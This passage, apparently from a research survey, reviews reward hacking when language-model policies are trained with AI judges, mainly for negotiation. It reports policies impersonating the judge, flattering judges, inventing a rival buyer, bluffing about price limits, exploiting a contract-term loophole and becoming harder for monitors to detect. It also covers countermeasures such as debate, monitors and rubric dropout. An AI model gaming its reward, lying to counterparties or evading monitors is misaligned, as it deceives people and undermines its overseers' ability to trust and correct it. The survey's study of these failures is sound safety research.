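Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a rubric judge, which let them measure how much damage each one did. Ordinary training on health questions raised their policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But a policy trained on instruction-following with the same bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard than one trained without it (10.5 against 8.5), so a benchmark that relies on another model's preferences can hide the harm.

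The team also used the planted biases to test detection, since they knew roughly when each exploit had taken hold. They built an agent that reads the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics in a training log without being told about the bias. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut has appeared, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began. Over six runs, the best version's estimate of the start was off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect the exploit in three of the six runs.

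All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, usually with visible signs such as particular words or blessings. The same method might detect compliments spreading through a negotiator's messages, but it would have more trouble detecting a lie about a rival buyer, which can look exactly like a true statement in the log.

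### A negotiation rubric without honesty

The following rubric is invented for illustration. A designer trains the seller of the antique chair on four criteria, and the reward is the share of points the seller earns.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Sells the chair for at least 90 dollars | 5 |
| Gives a reason for the price | 2 |
| Responds to the buyer's concerns | 1 |
| Parts on friendly terms | 2 |

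In one conversation, the seller admits that nobody else has asked about the chair and sells it for 85 dollars. She meets every criterion except the first, so her reward is 5/10, or 0.5. In another conversation, she invents a rival buyer who is coming at noon, sells the chair for 92 dollars and parts on friendly terms. Her reward is 1. The judge applied the rubric correctly both times, so a stronger judge would give the same rewards, and training would still favour the lie.

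Suppose the designer now adds 5 points for making no false claims. The honest seller and the liar then each earn 10 of 15 points, because the liar misses out on the same number of points that the lie gained. If honesty is worth 10 points instead, the honest seller gets 15 of 20 (0.75) and the liar gets 10 of 20 (0.5).

That assumes the judge catches every lie. If it catches a share p of them, the liar's average reward is

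(10 + 10(1 − p)) / 20 = 1 − p/2

Lying scores higher than honesty when the liar's average score is above 0.75, which happens when the judge catches fewer than half of the lies. If the judge catches 40% of them, the liar averages 0.80. To prevent this, the rubric has to give honesty enough weight and the judge has to catch enough of the lies.

No judge, however capable, can detect from the transcript alone that a seller has invented a rival buyer. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) therefore gave its honesty judge both sides' private price limits, and found that training bargaining agents on profit alone made them stronger negotiators but less honest.

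Their results also show that the criterion is hard to word. They rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie and 1 is misleading but technically true. Even before training, agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and their own was hidden. Outright lies were rare, so a rule against false claims would miss most of the dishonesty. For example, one seller called $1.95 a fair price for something it would have sold for $1.29.

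Other experiments suggest that a policy could gain by exploiting the omission. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), deception raised a negotiating agent's average result by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, while failed deals largely cancelled the gains from persuasion and coercion. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts from a client model that saw only their public statements. In the version that permitted deception, a Qwen agent's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it reviewed one session and rewrote its own instructions, and it made deceptive claims more often. Neither result comes from reinforcement learning on a rubric, but both show how much deception can improve an agent's results when nothing penalises it.

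A general criterion such as helpfulness or safety may not make up for a specific one missing from the rubric. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that a reward model for those two qualities can give high scores to replies that conceal what the agent did. SOTOPIA-RL rewarded several dimensions but not secrecy, and its agent got worse at keeping secrets. *Rubric Dropout* hides random parts of the rubric during training, which makes the listed criteria harder to game but doesn't add missing ones.

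## Which changes to training limit over-optimisation?

Even a strong judge with a careful rubric makes some mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, so researchers have also changed how the policy trains. They have kept it close to its starting version, varied the reward, given it an opponent, and used a second model to monitor for reward hacking. In most tests, these changes delayed or reduced the fall in true quality but did not rule it out. Nearly all the tests used mathematics, summaries or answers to single questions, so the effect on a policy trained to negotiate is largely an inference.

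### Staying close to the starting model

With a KL penalty, the reward for a response a to a prompt q becomes

R(q, a) − β log [π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)]

R is the judge's score, π is the probability that the policy now gives the response, and π₀ is the probability that its starting version gave it. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 1,000 times as likely, the natural logarithm of π/π₀ is about 6.9, and a weight of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.69 points.

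The penalty is based on the assumption that the judge is most reliable on the kind of text the starting model wrote. It applies to good and bad changes alike, so it slows useful learning too. It also does little about a bad habit that the starting model already has. Suppose the seller of the antique chair compliments the buyer in 20% of her messages before training, and the judge gives each compliment 0.5 undeserved points. Complimenting the buyer in every message makes compliments five times as likely, but at a weight of 0.1 the penalty for this is only about 0.16 points per message. The extra compliments add an average of 0.4 points per message, so training still favours flattery.

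Liu and colleagues tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 while training a policy with their largest non-reasoning judge. The reference judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had more success with a KL penalty, and more still with an alternative. They picture the reward as a landscape. Each point is one setting of the policy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the height is the average reward. They argue that an exploit is often a narrow peak, because a judge may give full marks to one odd arrangement of brackets and low marks to anything slightly different. A good answer keeps most of its score when the wording changes a little, so it sits on a broader hill. Gradient regularisation steers training toward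 the hills by subtracting a penalty for steepness:

J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the average reward, the gradient ∇J measures how steeply J changes with the parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a short way along it, and calculates the gradient again to see how the steepness changes.

The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems after training with a small language-model judge.

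| Safeguard | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the smaller policy learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags, and the larger one finished training far worse than it started. With gradient regularisation, a policy trained with a weaker judge also matched one trained with a stronger judge and no safeguard.

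Several differences might explain why the KL penalty helped here and not in the study by Liu and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength for each model, and the effect of a given weight depends on how the rewards are scaled. In their tests on written instructions, where the KL penalty also helped, they stopped training early, while Liu and colleagues kept training through the whole decline. The kind of exploit probably matters as well. The starting model hardly ever writes strings of stray tags, so a KL penalty strongly discourages them, but it discourages an exploit in ordinary prose much less. Neither study tested these explanations.

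Gradient regularisation adds little to training time. In one set-up, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

A related method keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets it, replacing the starting version in the formula with the current policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred a small policy's summaries to the reference ones 78.1% of the time with these resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Weakening the ordinary penalty didn't produce the same gain, so the resets seem to do more than give the policy extra freedom. However, they require many more training steps.

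None of these experiments involved a conversation, and in the mathematics tests the judge was given the correct answer. A negotiation judge has no such answer, and its weaknesses may differ. If it rewards compliments in almost any wording, the high reward for flattery covers a broad region rather than a narrow peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, although they didn't see this happen.

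### Combining several judges

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the reward when the models disagree.

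Here is an invented example with three judges and two messages from the seller of the chair.

| Message | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 9, 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Plain and honest | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5 | 5.6 |

One judge's weakness for flattery is enough to decide the average, but the other two rules favour the honest message.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on single answers to written instructions, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In some tests, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. When they trained a policy with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to have a weight of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation,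 and the policy learned much less. That weight is twice the largest Liu and colleagues tried, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

Running several models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the extra compute by giving one reward model three separate output layers, which worked about as well as three full models. This method is for trained reward models, so a designer who prompts commercial chat models as judges still has to pay for each one.

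Combining judges removes only the errors they don't share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a mathematics solution was four different models' average confidence that it was right. This reward was smoother than one model's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the average confidence kept rising. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the judges shared the opposite error and doubted the same correct answers. The trained model learned to refuse such questions, and a jury of judges didn't remove the problem.

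The closest evidence from social tasks comes from the SOTOPIA-RL agent. Five language-model judges rated it as clearly improved, but people saw hardly any improvement. However, those judges were used only to test the agent, not to train it. Taking the lowest score has another drawback when judges differ in strictness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the agent almost a point lower than GPT-4 did, so the lowest score would often just be Claude's. The designer would first have to put the judges' scores on a common scale.

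### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can also learn an easy trick to satisfy one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary because the rubric rewards good organisation. *Rubric Dropout* makes such tricks less dependable by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, and the program ignores the marks for the omitted ones, so the method needs no extra calls. All the responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria so that their rewards can be compared.

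The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The reference judge, used on separate sets of questions, was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table gives results for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is how far the training judge's score exceeded the reference judge's.

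| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Later reference score | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout barely changed the best score on medical questions and raised it by about two points on science questions. It mainly reduced the decline after the peak. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so dropout slowed reward hacking but did not stop it. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

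A fixed bias could explain a gap between the training judge's score and the reference score. There is stronger evidence of reward hacking when the reference score falls while the training judge's score rises.

The science result for the largest policy is fairly convincing, but the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Most set-ups had only one run. A 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with half the criteria dropped, had two runs, which scored 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so only the first of the two shows a gain, of 3 points.

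Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears entirely only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. Dropping whole groups scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, but the 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two repeated runs.

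Criterion dropout suits long rubrics, and the researchers' rubrics had about 30 criteria per question. A negotiation rubric may have only five or ten, and only one of them may penalise lying. If training drops that criterion in half the groups, a model selling something can earn a higher reward in those groups by inventing a rival buyer to raise the price. An obvious remedy is never to drop that criterion. The researchers suggest giving criteria different dropout rates, including zero, but didn't test this.

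### Adding an opponent

With the safeguards described so far, the judge has to find a response's faults by itself. Debate training adds a second player that is rewarded for pointing them out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

One player, the generator, writes a solution. Another, the critic, reads it and argues that it is wrong. A judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, without seeing the true answer. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

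A single policy, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns both roles under different prompts. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. The policy began slightly below the judge's level on these problems and soon passed it. The setup is meant to resemble a future in which each generation of models helps train a more capable one.

Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. It wrote comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic, used authoritative language, and declared some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its votes became a worse guide to which answers were correct. The policy's accuracy peaked and then fell.

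With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and the policy held its peak accuracy instead of losing it. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% on new problems compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers, a verifiable reward, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the verifiable one:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

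That percentage is imprecise because it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with correct answers. If that last run had peaked half a point higher or lower, the figure would have been about 40% or 50%. The steadier accuracy matters more, because a designer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, though a critique that short may be too brief to explain a subtle mistake. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions. They conceded often at first but rarely by the end of training, because conceding brought them no reward.

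When the team weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without private reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought the policy's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debate without training and with a critic free to agree, also found no benefit from replies.

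Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy improved there too, but reward hacking got worse because the critic learned to win with groundless objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier problems in the Wells experiment. The policy could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. But the experiments also differed in their models, problems and training methods, so this is only one possible cause. Together, the two experiments suggest that debate can help the generator even when the critic is dishonest, but that it protects the judge only when the rules constrain the critic.

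Debate is the most demanding of these safeguards to train. Only half of each training batch is used to improve the generator's solutions, and the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, so the policy took longer to reach its peak. Less demanding substitutes didn't work. Critics that didn't learn alongside the generator brought no improvement, and a judge that compared two solutions side by side was exploited even faster than one that read a single solution.

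Kenton and colleagues trained only on mathematics. They name subjective tasks as the next step.

### Detecting reward hacking during training

Another option is to have a second model, called a monitor, flag reward hacking as it happens. The training program then subtracts a penalty from the flagged response's reward or discards the response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests both methods on programming, medical chat and short biographies, with ten runs of each set-up.

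A monitor is also a proxy, so a policy can raise its reward either by giving up the bad behaviour or by making it harder to detect. Light penalties often failed to stop the hacking, while heavy ones suppressed more of it but made the monitor's output a larger part of the reward, which strengthened the incentive to evade detection. Discarding flagged responses gives the policy less information about the monitor. This helped with monitors of the policy's internal activity but not with monitors of its text.

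A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a policy to learn. Easier tasks also helped. Without a monitor, every run on hard programming problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones. That is a reason to train a negotiator on many scenarios in which an honest agent can reach a good deal.

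The medical chats come closest to a social task. Patients suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time, and the reward gave half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The policy learned to agree too readily. Wong and colleagues then made the monitors flag more responses, added easier questions, and used a more capable model as the monitor that read text. With the monitor that read internal activity, they discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them. Agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the faulty half marks, and accuracy barely changed. However, the behaviour was easy to define because these questions had a physician's answer to check against.

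OMAR's quality check on each utterance and the courtroom game's penalties for forbidden tactics were safeguards of this kind, and both helped. But a monitor has to read every episode, which takes about as much compute as running a second judge.

### Stopping at the right time

The simplest safeguard is to stop training when true quality peaks, which can work almost as well as the others. On the medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*, ordinary training peaked at 31.2 and the best dropout run at 31.5, so a designer who knew when to stop would have gained little from dropout. But the training judge's score kept rising for hundreds of steps after the ordinary run peaked at around step 240, so a designer could not have used that score to tell when to stop.

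Early stopping therefore needs a separate measure of quality. The steepness of the reward is one warning sign that needs no extra evaluation, because it rose as reward hacking began in the mathematics tests by Ackermann and colleagues. It could miss an exploit if the reward changes only gradually around it. A stronger judge from another company is more informative but can share the training judge's mistakes.

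Human ratings are the most direct measure but take a lot of work. In the SOTOPIA studies, with 28 conversations per agent, the difference between two agents had a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. For a fall of 0.3 points to equal two standard errors, people would have to rate about 600 conversations from each version of the policy. A practical compromise is to use a stronger judge to pick a few versions and have people rate only those.

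### What can a critic point to in a negotiation?

In mathematics, a critic can point to a line that adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. Even a weak judge can check the sum, however confidently the generator defends it. Kenton and colleagues warn that without facts it can check, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Even in mathematics, when they trained a critic using the correct answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions but made slow progress at convincing the judge.

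Debate is most likely to help with lies about recorded facts and with the terms of the deal. In the sale of the antique chair, a critic could expose an invented rival buyer if the judge can see the seller's private information, because the critic can quote the part that shows nobody else has asked about the chair. The critic could also argue that the seller should have held out for 95 dollars, but nobody knows whether the buyer would have paid that. If the critic called a compliment insincere and the seller's side called it friendly, the transcript would not settle the matter. On tact or trust, the critic would have little to offer except persuasion, which an unscrupulous negotiator also learns to use on the judge.

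## Can the outcome of a negotiation replace the judge?

A program can compute the reward from the recorded price of a completed deal, so flattery can't raise the reward unless it changes the deal. Agents trained this way have become very good at getting favourable terms, but they have also learned to bluff. Some have exploited the partner model or the rules of the simulation, much as other policies exploited judges.

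### Points as the reward in 2017

In Deal or No Deal, Lewis and colleagues rewarded each agent with the points it won, so the reward did not penalise dishonesty. In one negotiation with a person, an agent valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. It offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, the agent offered the worthless books as a concession, kept the hats and scored the maximum of 10 points, while the person got 6.

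The people in the training data were mostly honest, so a model that only imitates them rarely writes deceptive messages. If the model instead chooses messages by the points they are likely to earn, nothing discourages it from deceiving. The strongest agent combined reinforcement learning with planning. Before each message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result.

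When this agent reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points and the person 7.1. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of its dialogues, much less often than the imitator. Over all its dialogues it averaged 4.6 points, just below the imitator's 4.7. The agent kept rephrasing the same demand, which had worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in.

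### A buyer trained on price

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026) gives the fullest account of this approach with a modern language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products from another copy of the same model. They used 802 real Amazon listings for training and 128 for testing. On each turn, a player writes private reasoning, a message to the other side and a formal move, such as an offer of 35 dollars. The program reads the price from the formal move, so no model has to interpret what the players agreed.

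The reward for a deal is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P is the price and C is the seller's cost. The program clips the result to between −1 and 1. With a budget of 50 dollars, a cost of 30 and a price of 35, the buyer has saved 15 of a possible 20 dollars and earns 0.75. With a budget of 30, a cost of 40 and a price of 42, the formula gives −1.2, which becomes −1.

Ending without a deal earns 0, so the buyer does best in the second case by walking away. An offer above the budget or a message in the wrong format ends the episode with a reward of −1. The paper describes the penalty for overpriced deals as graded, but when the seller's cost exceeds the budget, every deal earns −1. The seller never accepts less than its cost, so the price exceeds the budget by at least the full gap between cost and budget.

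How the reward values walking away matters a good deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the reward didn't distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances. Reinforcement learning then led agents to close more deals, but on worse terms than they had learned to get from examples.

The price-trained buyer went through four phases. At first it opened with offers close to its budget, but over the first 12 training steps it learned to open much lower. From steps 12 to 20 its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and the average reward stalled. It then raised its opening offers slightly and began closing more deals again. After step 30 it lowered them again, but by then it argued well enough over several turns to close about 90% of the possible deals.

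One test product was a cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had $56. Before training, the buyer opened at $50 and then offered $56, which it called its maximum, and received a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25, and bought the cologne for $30, receiving a reward of about 0.79.

The table compares buyers on the test products, with the untrained Qwen3-30B as the seller. The third column is the average share of the gap between budget and cost that the buyer won in completed deals.

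| Buyer | Average reward | Share of the gap won | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.40 | 44% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | 0.34 | 37% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.11 | 17% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 24% | 73% |

GPT-5.4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 closed about as many deals as the trained buyer but paid more. But the trained buyer had practised against this seller and they hadn't. When the seller was GPT-5.4, which the trained buyer hadn't practised against, its deal rate fell to 75%, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%. The paper reports 0.408 both as the trained buyer's average reward in that test and as its share of the gap in completed deals. These can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations earned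 nothing. If the second figure is correct, the average reward was at most 0.31, which is still well above GPT-5.4's 0.18.

### Small sellers and longer contracts

When two sides negotiate only a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used contracts with seven to ten terms. The two sides want opposite things on some terms, such as price. Other terms matter more to one side than to the other, so both can gain by trading concessions across terms.

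The sellers were four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model, trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers. A deal earned the seller a reward between 0, for its worst possible contract, and 1, for its best. Failing to agree earned −0.3, and malformed messages and taking too long brought small penalties. After training, each seller took part in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

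The table gives average scores for the outcome alone, without the small penalties. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.

| Seller | Before training | Lower learning rate, 104 steps | Tripled learning rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion parameters | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
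| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the lower rate, training improved the largest model most and didn't improve the smallest at all. Tripling the rate clearly helped the two small models, so the lower rate was partly responsible for their weak results. Size may not explain the rest, because the two small models have a different architecture, the large ones used more computing power, and each version was trained only once.

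As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The trained 12-billion-parameter model beat both, but it already matched them before training. On used-car sales, a kind of deal not used in training, only two of the eight gains were distinguishable from zero.

### Gaming the simulation

A formula avoids a judge's errors in reading the transcript, but the price it uses depends on a partner model that also makes mistakes. Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 dollars agrees to sell for 20 to a buyer with a budget of 50. The formula gives the buyer a reward of 1.5, clipped to the maximum of 1, and training reinforces whatever wording led to the mistake. The researchers who trained the Qwen buyer therefore had their program intercept every seller reply that broke the cost limit. This prevents sales below cost, but the seller can still concede too readily when the buyer calls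 an offer "final".

Tabacof and Joglekar trained another copy of the smallest model to push harder against its partners, using ten times the lower learning rate, and its average score rose from 0.422 to 0.473. The whole gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the training buyers, and none came from those with Claude Sonnet 5. Because there was only one test buyer from each company, the cause could be a quirk of GPT-5.6-Terra rather than its relation to the training buyers. More than half of the seller's messages began "I appreciate", and 92% contained stray fragments of code.

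The software also had a flaw. During training, a seller could add new terms while accepting an offer, and the program counted them even if the buyer had never offered them. These terms did not count in the tests, but the seller trained at the highest rate still added them to 56% of the acceptances that closed its deals. Untrained sellers and those trained at the lower rate did so in 5% or fewer. This suggests that the policy had learned to use the loophole, which required no persuasion.

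Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that "a programmatic reward is still a proxy." In their runs, KL distance from the starting model was not a warning sign. The seller that failed most of their checks had a distance of 0.31, while a 31-billion-parameter seller that passed all the planned checks had a distance of 0.44.

### What the price doesn't measure

The buyer of the cologne closed the deal at $30 by saying "I can go no higher," although it had another $26 to spend. The seller had already claimed that it couldn't go below $30, when its cost was $23.24. Many people would accept both statements as ordinary haggling, but a lie about a safety defect would have earned the same reward. Policies rewarded by simulated jurors and users learned to deceive for the same reason. A program could compare a claimed limit with the real one, but another language model would usually have to find the claim in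 the conversation first.

The other side's welfare is easier to include in the reward. In the scaling study, the reward counted only the seller's result. When the 12- and 31-billion-parameter sellers were trained at the lower rate, buyers lost about nine-tenths of what the sellers gained. At the tripled rate, buyers lost about half of what the sellers gained, and the two sides together came out ahead.

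The designer of a simulation knows both sides' values, so they could reward some concern for the partner. In the first example of Deal or No Deal, Ann could get her 7 points from a deal that gave Ben 6 or from one that gave him 8. Adding a tenth of Ben's points to her reward makes the first deal worth 7.6 and the second 7.8. Outside a simulation, the designer would need to know Ben's private values to compute this reward. The buyer's formula has the same limitation, since it requires the seller's cost.

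The reward also leaves out future dealings, because the episode ends with the deal. In one test, the seller pleaded desperately for a higher price. The trained buyer earned 0.70 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.38, which the paper presents as resistance to emotional manipulation. That description is fair if the seller is acting, but if the seller really is desperate, the buyer has taken advantage of someone who may never deal with it again, and its reward is no lower.

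Supporters of computed rewards reply that ratings have a worse fault, which is that they can reward pleasantness over good bargaining. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that human raters tend to prefer agreeable language to sound strategy, and that models trained on their ratings concede too readily. In their setup, a seller divides a limited number of messages among several buyers with hidden budgets. Untrained models tended to settle on the highest early bidder, while a seller trained on profit learned to probe for buyers who could pay more. A judge who read only one of those conversations couldn't tell whether another buyer could pay more.

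The opposing view is that most social goals have no such measure. No formula shows whether a friend felt comforted, whether a refusal was tactful, or whether a negotiator was "versatile" as Kwon and colleagues' users meant it. Even the Werewolf agents in OMAR, which trained on wins and losses, needed a judge to check their messages.

Each position is reasonable for some tasks. In a one-off sale between strangers, the price covers most of what matters, and fixed rules against lying can cover some of the rest. When two colleagues divide up work, the terms they agree on cover much less of what matters.

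### Using the model only as a guide

A designer can also define success by the outcome and use a language model judge's scores only to speed up learning. The scores can help with credit assignment, but simply adding them to the outcome reward also rewards the policy for raising its scores without improving the outcome.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the underlying theorem in 1999. At each turn, the program adds

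F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards, s is the conversation before the turn and s′ is the conversation after it. The potential Φ is a number for how promising the conversation looks, and here a language model supplies it.

Here is an invented example with three turns, no discount, and a judge that likes flattery. Both sellers start from the same conversation.

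| | Plain seller | Flattering seller |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Potential after turn 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Potential after turn 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Potential at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping at each turn | +3, −1, −4 | +7, 0, −9 |
| Reward from the deal | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The flattering seller gets a large bonus on the first turn and pays it back on the last. In both columns the shaping adds up to −2, because every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

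(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (0 − Φ₂) = −Φ₀

*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the same result for episodes of any fixed length. The policy can't change the starting potential, so every policy loses the same amount on average and the best one stays the best. If the program had added the judge's scores directly to the outcome, the plain seller (scored 5 and 4) would have totaled 17 and the flattering seller (scored 9 and 9) would have totaled 24.

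*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this holds even when the potential is wrong, provided that it is zero at the end of every episode. If the judge's last scores, 4 and 9, stayed in place instead, the totals would be 10 and 13, and flattery would again earn the higher total.

Other bonuses have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes, which in a negotiation would mean needless talk. SocialRL's turn rewards are bonuses of this kind. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that designers of any system that uses a language model's feedback should use the potential-based form or explain why they don't.

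The theorem is about the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it. A poor potential can still waste time by steering the policy toward bad strategies early on. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided turn-by-turn guidance partly because it would introduce the judge's assumptions about good strategy. Shaping also has no effect if GRPO compares the totals of whole conversations that began in the same way, because it lowers them all equally. It can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual turns.

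The guarantee also means that shaping can't correct the outcome reward. Even if dishonest conversations have a low potential, the best policy still lies when lying brings the best price, so honesty has to be part of the reward itself.

### Learning from unreliable rankings

Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, tested a related method. A language model compares pairs of consecutive situations and picks the one closer to the goal. A smaller model learns a score σ from these choices, and the reward for a step is the change in that score:

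r = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

If the language model gives inconsistent answers when repeatedly asked to compare two states, training pushes their scores together. The reward for moving between them is then close to zero, so the policy learns little from comparisons that the model can't make reliably.

The single-agent tests used small grid worlds, where an agent finds keys and opens doors, and simulated robots. On the grid worlds, GPT-4 ranked 98% to 100% of pairs correctly, while the small Llama-3 8B ranked only 54% to 69% correctly. With rankings from GPT-4 or the larger Llama-3 70B, agents on the grid worlds learned faster from changes in the score than from the score itself. With rankings from the two weakest models, agents failed on the harder grids with either method.

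In Lin's simulated test, each ranking was right only 60% of the time, but ranking each pair ten times brought agents close to the best possible result. Those errors were random, however. Repetition would not correct a judge that always prefers flattery, because it would make the same error each time.

The invariance theorem doesn't protect this method, because the score changes are the whole reward, with no separate outcome. They add up to the final score minus the first, so the policy is still trained to reach whatever situation the model rates highest. In most of the tests, Lin also had to subtract a small penalty for each step to prevent reward hacking.

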